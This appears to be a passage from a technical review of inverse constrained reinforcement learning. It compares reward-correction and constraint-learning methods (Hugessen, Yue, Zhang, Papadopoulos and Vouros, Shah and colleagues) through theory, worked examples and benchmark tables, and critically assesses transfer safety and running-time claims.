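The expression in braces is zero when π is the expert's own policy, so the minimum over π is never above zero. The minimum is zero only if no policy scores higher than the expert on reward minus cost. Solving the simpler game therefore means finding a penalty that makes the expert optimal. In the three-route example, any penalty of 1 or more on route A does this, provided route B has no penalty.

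The theorem has a second part, which concerns costs that are weighted sums of fixed features, with weights of either sign. It states that any solution of the corresponding reward-learning game, in which the policy player moves first, also solves the constraint problem. The proof swaps the order of the players with Sion's minimax theorem, which allows this when the sets involved are convex and one of them is compact. (One step treats the reachable combinations of feature totals as a product of separate ranges. That is wrong, because no driver can take A on every trip and also B on every trip, but the true set is convex anyway.)

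This second part doesn't guarantee that the learned cost is useful. If the policy always takes B, it matches the expert, and the game's value is zero for any cost, even one that is zero everywhere. But with zero cost everywhere, the best policy takes A. The learned cost is useful only if the policy and cost form a true equilibrium, in which the policy couldn't do better by changing routes. A learner that stops as soon as its policy imitates the expert may not have found such a pair.

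### The conflict with bounded costs

A feasibility function ζ between 0 and 1 gives a cost of at most 1, so a class of such costs is not closed under scaling. Without a multiplier, this cap limits how strongly the learner can penalise any behaviour. If route A earned 20 and route B earned 10, no cost of at most 1 would make B the better route.

Scaling also conflicts with the safety theorem of Kim and colleagues, which assumes a bounded class of candidates. However, neural networks usually fall outside the theorem's assumptions even without scaling.

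A capped class still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. Let the candidate costs range from 0 to R, and let each policy πᵢ maximise reward minus cᵢ. The expert's policy is one of the options, so πᵢ's extra cost under cᵢ can't exceed the extra reward it earns. Write G for the average reward gained over the expert, and ε for the average regret when costs are at most 1, which grows in proportion to R for larger costs. If the learner picks one of its N policies at random for each episode, the definition of regret gives

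excess true cost ≤ G/R + εT and reward shortfall ≤ RεT.

With 1,000 steps, ε = 0.01, G = 400 and R = 20, the policy could exceed the expert's true cost by up to 30. Raising R to 100 reduces this to 14 but increases the possible shortfall in reward from 200 to 1,000. The original theorem allows an excess cost of 10 and no shortfall in reward, so the multiplier does improve the worst-case guarantee.

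Hugessen and colleagues tried two kinds of output for the cost network. Their basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the known reward by its running mean and variance, so that a cost of 20 should be large enough. Another drawback of clipping is that the gradient disappears wherever the output is outside this range. Their second design uses a leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive outputs and shrinks negative ones, and penalises the squared cost of the expert's data. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles the output of such a network, so the class is closed under scaling. However, this design allows slightly negative costs, which act as small bonuses.

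### The comparison with Lagrangian ICRL

Hugessen and colleagues compared their versions with the benchmark study's maximum-entropy method, which has a multiplier, and with its baseline that adds log ζ to the reward. They ran five seeds on each of the five benchmark robots and trained their own versions for 5 million environment steps. They divided feasible rewards by the expert's return, pooled the results across robots, and computed 95% confidence intervals for the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of the runs, and the average shortfall from the expert.

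The basic version had a lower violation rate than the maximum-entropy method, and the difference was significant on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was usually higher, but the difference was not always significant. The full version, with the squared penalty, separate value functions and resets, had significantly higher feasible reward on all four statistics and a significantly lower violation rate on three. The four statistics summarise the same 25 runs, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

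The results for single robots are less clear. On three of the five robots, at least one of the new versions earned clearly more reward than the maximum-entropy method with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the intervals overlapped for both reward and violation rate. Hugessen and colleagues tested five versions, so the best result on any one robot was partly due to chance. They also chose between two learning rates for the cost network on each robot, while the baselines used the benchmark's published settings.

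Imperfect demonstrations were a harder test for reward learning, because the benchmark study had found Lagrangian methods more robust to them. On Half-Cheetah, Hugessen and colleagues used datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the limit. The full version earned more feasible reward than the maximum-entropy method at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods had violation rates near zero. The log ζ baseline earned no feasible reward, so the benchmark study's finding seems specific to that baseline.

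The main comparison changes two things at once, since the new versions use SAC and the benchmark's methods use PPO.

| | With a multiplier | Without a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | maximum-entropy method | log ζ baseline |
| SAC | Hugessen and colleagues' reimplementation | their basic and full versions |

The main result compares the top left cell with the bottom right. In the SAC row, dropping the multiplier helped a lot, but the reimplementation did poorly at every setting tried and may not represent what SAC with a multiplier can do. In the PPO row, dropping it did not reliably help. On Walker, for example, the log ζ baseline collected 28 and the maximum-entropy method collected 127. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude that reward learning can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better. They also report large differences between seeds.

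### Is the learned penalty still a constraint?

The argument for learning a constraint was that it should carry over to new tasks, where a penalty may be too small. Hugessen and colleagues argue, but did not test, that their method keeps this advantage. They reason that its learned cost equals the one Lagrangian ICRL would find, up to a constant factor, so a later user can impose it as a constraint and fit a new multiplier to get the right scale.

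In their survey, Liu and colleagues question whether learning a reward and then extracting the constraint from it is any simpler than learning the constraint directly, though they consider the approach worth exploring. Reward learning recovers r − λ*c, where λ* is the correct multiplier. They argue that extracting c requires knowing λ*, and that finding λ* means solving the original constrained problem.

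This objection matters less because the reward r is known, so the learner can subtract it to get λ*c without finding λ*. For a hard constraint, λ*c is positive in exactly the same states as c, so it forbids the same states. For a soft constraint, the learner can measure the expert's average λ*c on the demonstrations and use that as the budget. The unknown factor λ* then appears on both sides of the constraint and cancels. The new task needs only one constrained solve, which an agent that learned the constraint by ICRL would also need.

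Without a separate multiplier, the relative sizes of learned costs can also be misleading. Suppose the expert avoids two shortcuts, one that would earn 1 extra and one that would earn 10. Penalties just above 1 and 10 explain this behaviour. But if a new agent treats these penalties as costs under a soft budget, it can take the first shortcut ten times as often as the second, although the expert never took either. With a multiplier λ and a cost capped at 1, the learner can give both shortcuts a cost near 1 and rely on λ to deter the agent. The multiplier therefore separates how forbidden a shortcut is from how much reward it offers. Under a hard constraint this difference doesn't matter, except that a threshold must be chosen below which a learned cost counts as zero.

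### Reward correction against constraint learning

Yue and colleagues compare the two approaches formally. They call the multiplier-free approach inverse reward correction, in which the learner looks for a correction Δr that makes the expert optimal for r + Δr. For each approach, they ask how many samples a learner needs to estimate the whole set of corrections or costs consistent with the expert's behaviour. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a learner that can sample every state-action pair equally often.

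With S states, A actions, rewards of at most R_max and a permitted error of ε, the bounds are

reward correction: Õ(4γ²R_max²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²))

constraint learning: Õ(γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)).

σ grows as the smallest difference in long-run reward between actions shrinks. It appears because a constraint learner has to decide, for every action the expert avoids, whether that action would have earned more. If it would have, it must be forbidden, since otherwise the expert would have taken it; other avoided actions need not be forbidden, because the expert had no reason to take them. A reward corrector can skip this classification and only has to make the expert's actions the best ones.

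Yue and colleagues emphasise the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9, but σ can matter more. With the settings of the earlier BEAR example, a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.9, the formulas give about 640 million samples for reward correction and 59 trillion for constraint learning, a ratio of about 93,000, again leaving out the hidden factors. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that constraint learning needs more samples. An error of 0.1 in a reward correction may also matter more or less than an error of 0.1 in a cost. The limits also do not include the computation that nested solves require.

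#### Safety in a new environment

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a cost learned in one environment prevents an agent in another from entering any place that is forbidden and tempting in both. The proof is that such a place has a positive cost, so a budget of zero rules out any policy that might go there. The guarantee does not cover places that were forbidden but not tempting in the first environment, because the demonstrations provide no evidence about them.

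They also derive conditions under which a fixed correction fails. Their numerical example is a grid with a goal worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.7. At one square, the agent can go up through a forbidden square or right around it. The learned correction of −3 makes going up worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9, while going right is worth 2.4. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves are partly random. Going up is now worth 6.8 and going right 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden square. This would happen even without the randomness, because doubling the goal's value alone would make going right worth 4.8, still below 6.8.

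Soft constraints give less protection. In one grid world, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The corrected reward kept the agent within its budget up to 1.4 but not from 1.6, while the learned cost kept it within budget at every value. But a learned cost can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the true cost of a square is 1, the learner has inferred 0.85, and the budget, ignoring discounting, is 0.8. Both costs rule out a path that always crosses the square. If the agent's move onto the square now succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within budget, but the expected true cost is 0.9, which exceeds it.

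#### The transfer experiments

The main tests used four 7-by-7 grids. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 in the source environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the targets, where random moves were also twice as common. In the source environments, policies trained with reward correction reached the expert's reward and zero cost sooner than those trained with learned costs. In the targets, the reward-correction policies broke the constraint, while the learned costs gave safe policies with rewards close to the expert's. Each result averages three seeds. A penalty chosen for a goal worth 1 is unlikely to outweigh a reward of 7 or 15, so these tests show that the failure can happen but not how common it would be.

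In a milder test on Half-Cheetah, Yue and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every observation. Reward correction again learned faster in the source and became unsafe in the target, where the learned cost did better. A 10% increase in reward can overcome only a penalty that was barely large enough, so the noise may have contributed more to the unsafe behaviour, but the experiment changed both together. It also used the basic version with clipped costs, not the full version that Hugessen and colleagues recommend.

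The apparent contradiction comes mostly from how each group would reuse what it learned. Yue and colleagues add the correction to the new reward at its old weight, and their results are strong evidence against doing that. Hugessen and colleagues would instead impose it as a constraint with a new multiplier. In the grid example, a cost of 3 on the forbidden square and a budget of zero would block the square however much the goal was worth. The missing experiment would learn the cost without a multiplier and compare it with an ICRL cost, using both as constraints in the new environment.

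Such an experiment would have to restrict the correction to penalties, because a bonus of 1.5 on the expert's detour explains the expert's choice as well as a penalty of 1.5 on the short route does, but doesn't mark anything as forbidden. The general definition of a reward correction allows bonuses, but Hugessen and colleagues largely exclude them.

A transferred cost function can be safe and still produce a poor policy, for example by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Yue and colleagues therefore bound how much reward can be lost by transferring a cost function. The loss is small if the two environments have similar dynamics and the learned cost function already works well with the new reward. The bound also assumes that every policy visits every safe state with some minimum probability, and it contains a constant that shrinks exponentially with the planning horizon. With γ = 0.9,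 rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, that constant includes a factor of e⁻²⁰, about two billionths, so the bound is of little use for practical problems.

### Conditions for an optimum

A learner that knows the dynamics can test a constraint against a demonstration without training any policy. Suppose an expert chooses a position u to minimise (u − 3)², subject to an unknown limit u ≤ d, and stops at u = 2. At a constrained optimum, the slope of the objective and the multiplier λ must sum to zero, so 2(u − 3) + λ = 0 and λ = 2. A positive multiplier means that the limit is active, so d = 2. If the expert had stopped at u = 3, the multiplier would have been zero, and the demonstration would have shown only that d is at least 3.

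These requirements are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) applies them to systems with known linear dynamics, a quadratic objective and limits that are straight lines or flat surfaces. If the learner knows when the expert was touching a limit, it can find the limit exactly by solving linear equations. In two dimensions, for example, two different points on a straight wall determine the wall.

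The learner usually doesn't know those moments. In that case, Papadimitriou and Li choose the limit and a multiplier for every time step to minimise the KKT residual, the amount by which the demonstrations fail to satisfy the conditions. Finding either the limit or the multipliers with the other fixed is a least-squares problem. The algorithm alternates between the two and converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. If there are several limits, it adds them one at a time until the residual stops falling by much.

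The method still uses the multiplier but finds it by least squares instead of policy training. Papadimitriou and Li argue that this is also more efficient than earlier methods, which needed integer programming to decide which limits were active. In their simulations, the inferred limits were less conservative than a recent baseline's, with comparable safety. The method is less general, however, because it needs equations for the dynamics, constraints with a simple shape and an expert who is close to optimal. If the expert in the example above carelessly stopped at 1.9, the learner would infer a limit of 1.9.

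### Counterfactual trajectories in a learned model

Zhang and colleagues keep the optimality conditions but drop the known equations. Their method, CF-KKT, trains a neural network to predict the next state from the expert's own recorded steps. It then generates its evidence of forbidden behaviour inside this model:

1. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and add random noise to the expert's actions.
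2. Predict where the altered actions would lead, add up the reward, and add an estimate of what could still be earned from the last state.
3. Do the same with the expert's original actions, using the same model.
4. If the altered version earns more, train the constraint network to give it a positive average cost.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is exactly optimal and the predictions are exact, an altered stretch that earns more reward must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have done better by following it. In the three-route example, A gets a cost because changing B to A raises the reward, while C gets none because changing B to C lowers it. A maximum-entropy learner would have put some cost on C as well.

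A second part of the training loss applies the KKT conditions to the expert's data, one step at a time. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but when Zhang and colleagues tried to enforce those links, the loss became infinite or undefined on two robots, and the reward collapsed in the other environments. They therefore left the links out and computed each step's multiplier from the learned cost.

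Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler case, in which the learner knows that the constraint is a position limit and has to find only its value. An integer programme based on the learned model used a single expert trajectory to estimate Half-Cheetah's limit as −2.98, compared with the true value of −3. For Ant it gave −2.05, an error that they link to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

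When the shape of the constraint was unknown, the comparison was with ICSDICE, an offline method that Quan and colleagues published in 2024. ICSDICE needs two fixed datasets, one from the expert and one from policies that may break the constraint. According to Zhang and colleagues, it constructs a distribution of behaviour with a higher reward than the expert's and uses it to locate unsafe regions. This is a form of distribution correction, which reweights recorded steps much as importance sampling reweights trajectories from an older policy.

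Reweighting existing trajectories replaces generating new ones through an inner solve, so the learner never has to act during training. However, the data must already include unsafe behaviour, and reweighting cannot add a route that is missing. CF-KKT needs only the expert's data, but its synthetic trajectories stay close to the demonstrations, where the model is most reliable.

In four maze-like navigation tasks, Zhang and colleagues divided the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas by their combined area. This score averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, they counted the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as unsafe, so the score depends on how well the method ranks positions and doesn't test whether the network's own threshold is right.

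On simulated robots, both methods used 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps from worse policies. Zhang and colleagues then trained one final policy offline for each learned constraint, leaving out every recorded step that the constraint marked as unsafe. The table shows averages over ten seeds, with violations counted in steps per 1,000-step episode.

| Robot | ICSDICE: reward | ICSDICE: violating steps | CF-KKT: reward | CF-KKT: violating steps |
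|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, first task | 1,257 | 87.5 | 1,130 | 2.8 |
| Blocked Ant | 2,265 | 82.3 | 2,449 | 15.3 |
| Blocked Hopper | 420 | 110.6 | 454 | 17.6 |

CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations on each of the five robots tested. Results varied widely between seeds, especially for ICSDICE, whose standard deviation on the first Ant task was 117. CF-KKT needs a known, differentiable reward, and the terms of its loss need weights that differ between environments. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare CF-KKT with an online Lagrangian method, so the results don't show how much accuracy the learner loses by avoiding inner solves.

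### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Another approach does not infer constraints in the usual sense. As in the proof of the zero duality gap, mixing the occupancy measures of two policies averages their costs, so a mixture of two policies that are within budget also stays within budget, whatever the cost function is. Suppose one safe driver never takes route A and another takes it on 5% of trips. A new driver can then take A on 3% of trips without knowing the constraint, provided the rest of the behaviour is the same mixture of the two.

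According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), CoCoRL (Lindner et al., 2024) learns a convex set of safe behaviour directly from demonstrations without needing to know the experts' rewards, and offers safety guarantees and transfer to new tasks. The set replaces the cycle of guessing a constraint and training a policy under it. A new task still requires finding the best policy inside the set, but the set stays fixed.

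The set can exclude policies that satisfy the true constraint. If the true budget allowed A on 10% of trips, the two drivers' demonstrations would not reveal this, and a policy that took A on 6% of trips would fall outside the set. More varied demonstrations enlarge the set, but repeating the same task adds almost nothing. The guarantee concerns the experts' average costs under a soft constraint. A single recorded trip may have an unusually high cost, so the learner needs enough trips from each expert to estimate the average.

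### Safety inside the value function

Papadopoulos and Vouros train a safe policy directly, without recovering a constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, modifies SAC and uses a discriminator network to estimate how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. In familiar states, the learner updates its value estimates with the known reward as usual. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the reward with a penalty, the logarithm of the discriminator's output, and pushes the value of every action below the value of the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula picks the least similar state, presumably by mistake.) Actions that lead back to familiar states keep a higher value, so an agent that strays can still return.

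There is one training run and no separate constrained problem. The discriminator, the value functions and the policy all change together.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, using 40 demonstrations per task that a person recorded with a keyboard. The table compares SafeQIL with the benchmark study's variational ICRL method and with SAC trained on the reward alone. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost, over three seeds.

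| Task | SafeQIL | Variational ICRL | SAC, reward only | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point robot, circle inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, press buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, push a box | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

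On every task, SafeQIL was safer than SAC and had a lower average cost than Anwar and colleagues' method. The variational method was safer than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, and on the circle task it was better overall, with a fifth of the cost and almost the same reward. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both car tasks, so it avoided many hazards but made little progress on the tasks themselves.

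The comparison has the same flaw as the one by Hugessen and colleagues, because the ICRL methods trained their policies with PPO. On the first task, PPO trained on the reward alone had a cost of 57 to 61, compared with 49 for SAC. SafeQIL cut SAC's cost by 30%. With one group of settings, the method of Anwar and colleagues cut PPO's cost by 25%, though results varied enormously between seeds.

More demonstrations made almost every method worse, including SafeQIL. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the person's driving style changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. A method that treats unfamiliar states as dangerous depends heavily on which states are in the data. It also learns only a discriminator that can be transferred to a new task or another robot, and this discriminator recognises the old demonstrations but does not represent the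 constraint behind them.

### Do these methods save time?

Among the newer papers, only *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for both its own method and an ICRL method. It studies experts who obey the same rules but want different things, such as hikers who all avoid water while some prefer grass and others rocks. Its algorithm, MOCI, estimates which type of expert produced each trajectory, adjusts the reward weights for each type, and then forbids unvisited squares one at a time as long as this raises the likelihood enough. Because MOCI adjusts the reward weights itself, it does not need the reward in advance.

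On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with the method of Anwar and colleagues and with a greedy method derived from Scobee and Sastry's. Their table gives no units for the running times, but the other timings in the paper are in seconds.

| Method | Running time | Mean squared error of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood method | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| MOCI | 0.69 | 0.027 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 8.90 | 0.36 |

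MOCI was about 13 times faster than ICRL, but Shah and colleagues attribute ICRL's longer time mainly to its neural network, which is unnecessary on a grid of 25 squares. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much time nesting adds, and MOCI is also heavily nested. For each type of expert, it recomputes the normalising constant at every adjustment of the reward weights and again for every square it considers forbidding. With two types, ten rounds, and 20 adjustments and five added squares per round, each square chosen from 15 candidates, that would be about 1,900 passes through the decision process. The repetition adds little time because each pass covers only 1,250 combinations of 25 squares, five actions and ten time steps. The older greedy method, which also recomputes everything after each new constraint, was the fastest of the three.

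The savings don't extend to robots, where no such pass exists. Even on grids, MOCI's time rose from about 0.3 seconds at 5 by 5 to between 1.6 and 4.7 seconds at 10 by 10, depending on trajectory length. The method handles only hard constraints, must be given the number of expert types, and sometimes forbids harmless squares that nobody visited.

The multiplier-free method probably saves little computation per step, because when the policy and multiplier train together, the dual step it removes is a single addition. The full version by Hugessen and colleagues also keeps the separate value function for cost. Any real saving would have to come from needing fewer environment steps or less tuning. The Half-Cheetah curves of Yue and colleagues suggest such a saving, since reward correction reached a violation rate of zero in fewer steps, but they come from three seeds and include no running times.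 Hugessen and colleagues report the time for their own runs but not for the Lagrangian baseline.

The offline and model-based methods could save far more, because they replace millions of simulator steps with a fixed dataset and one final round of policy training. ICSDICE used 250,000 recorded steps, a fortieth of the 10 million in the joint-training illustration. But each recorded step can pass through the networks many times, and fitting a model or a set of weights also takes computation, so the running time may not fall by the same factor.
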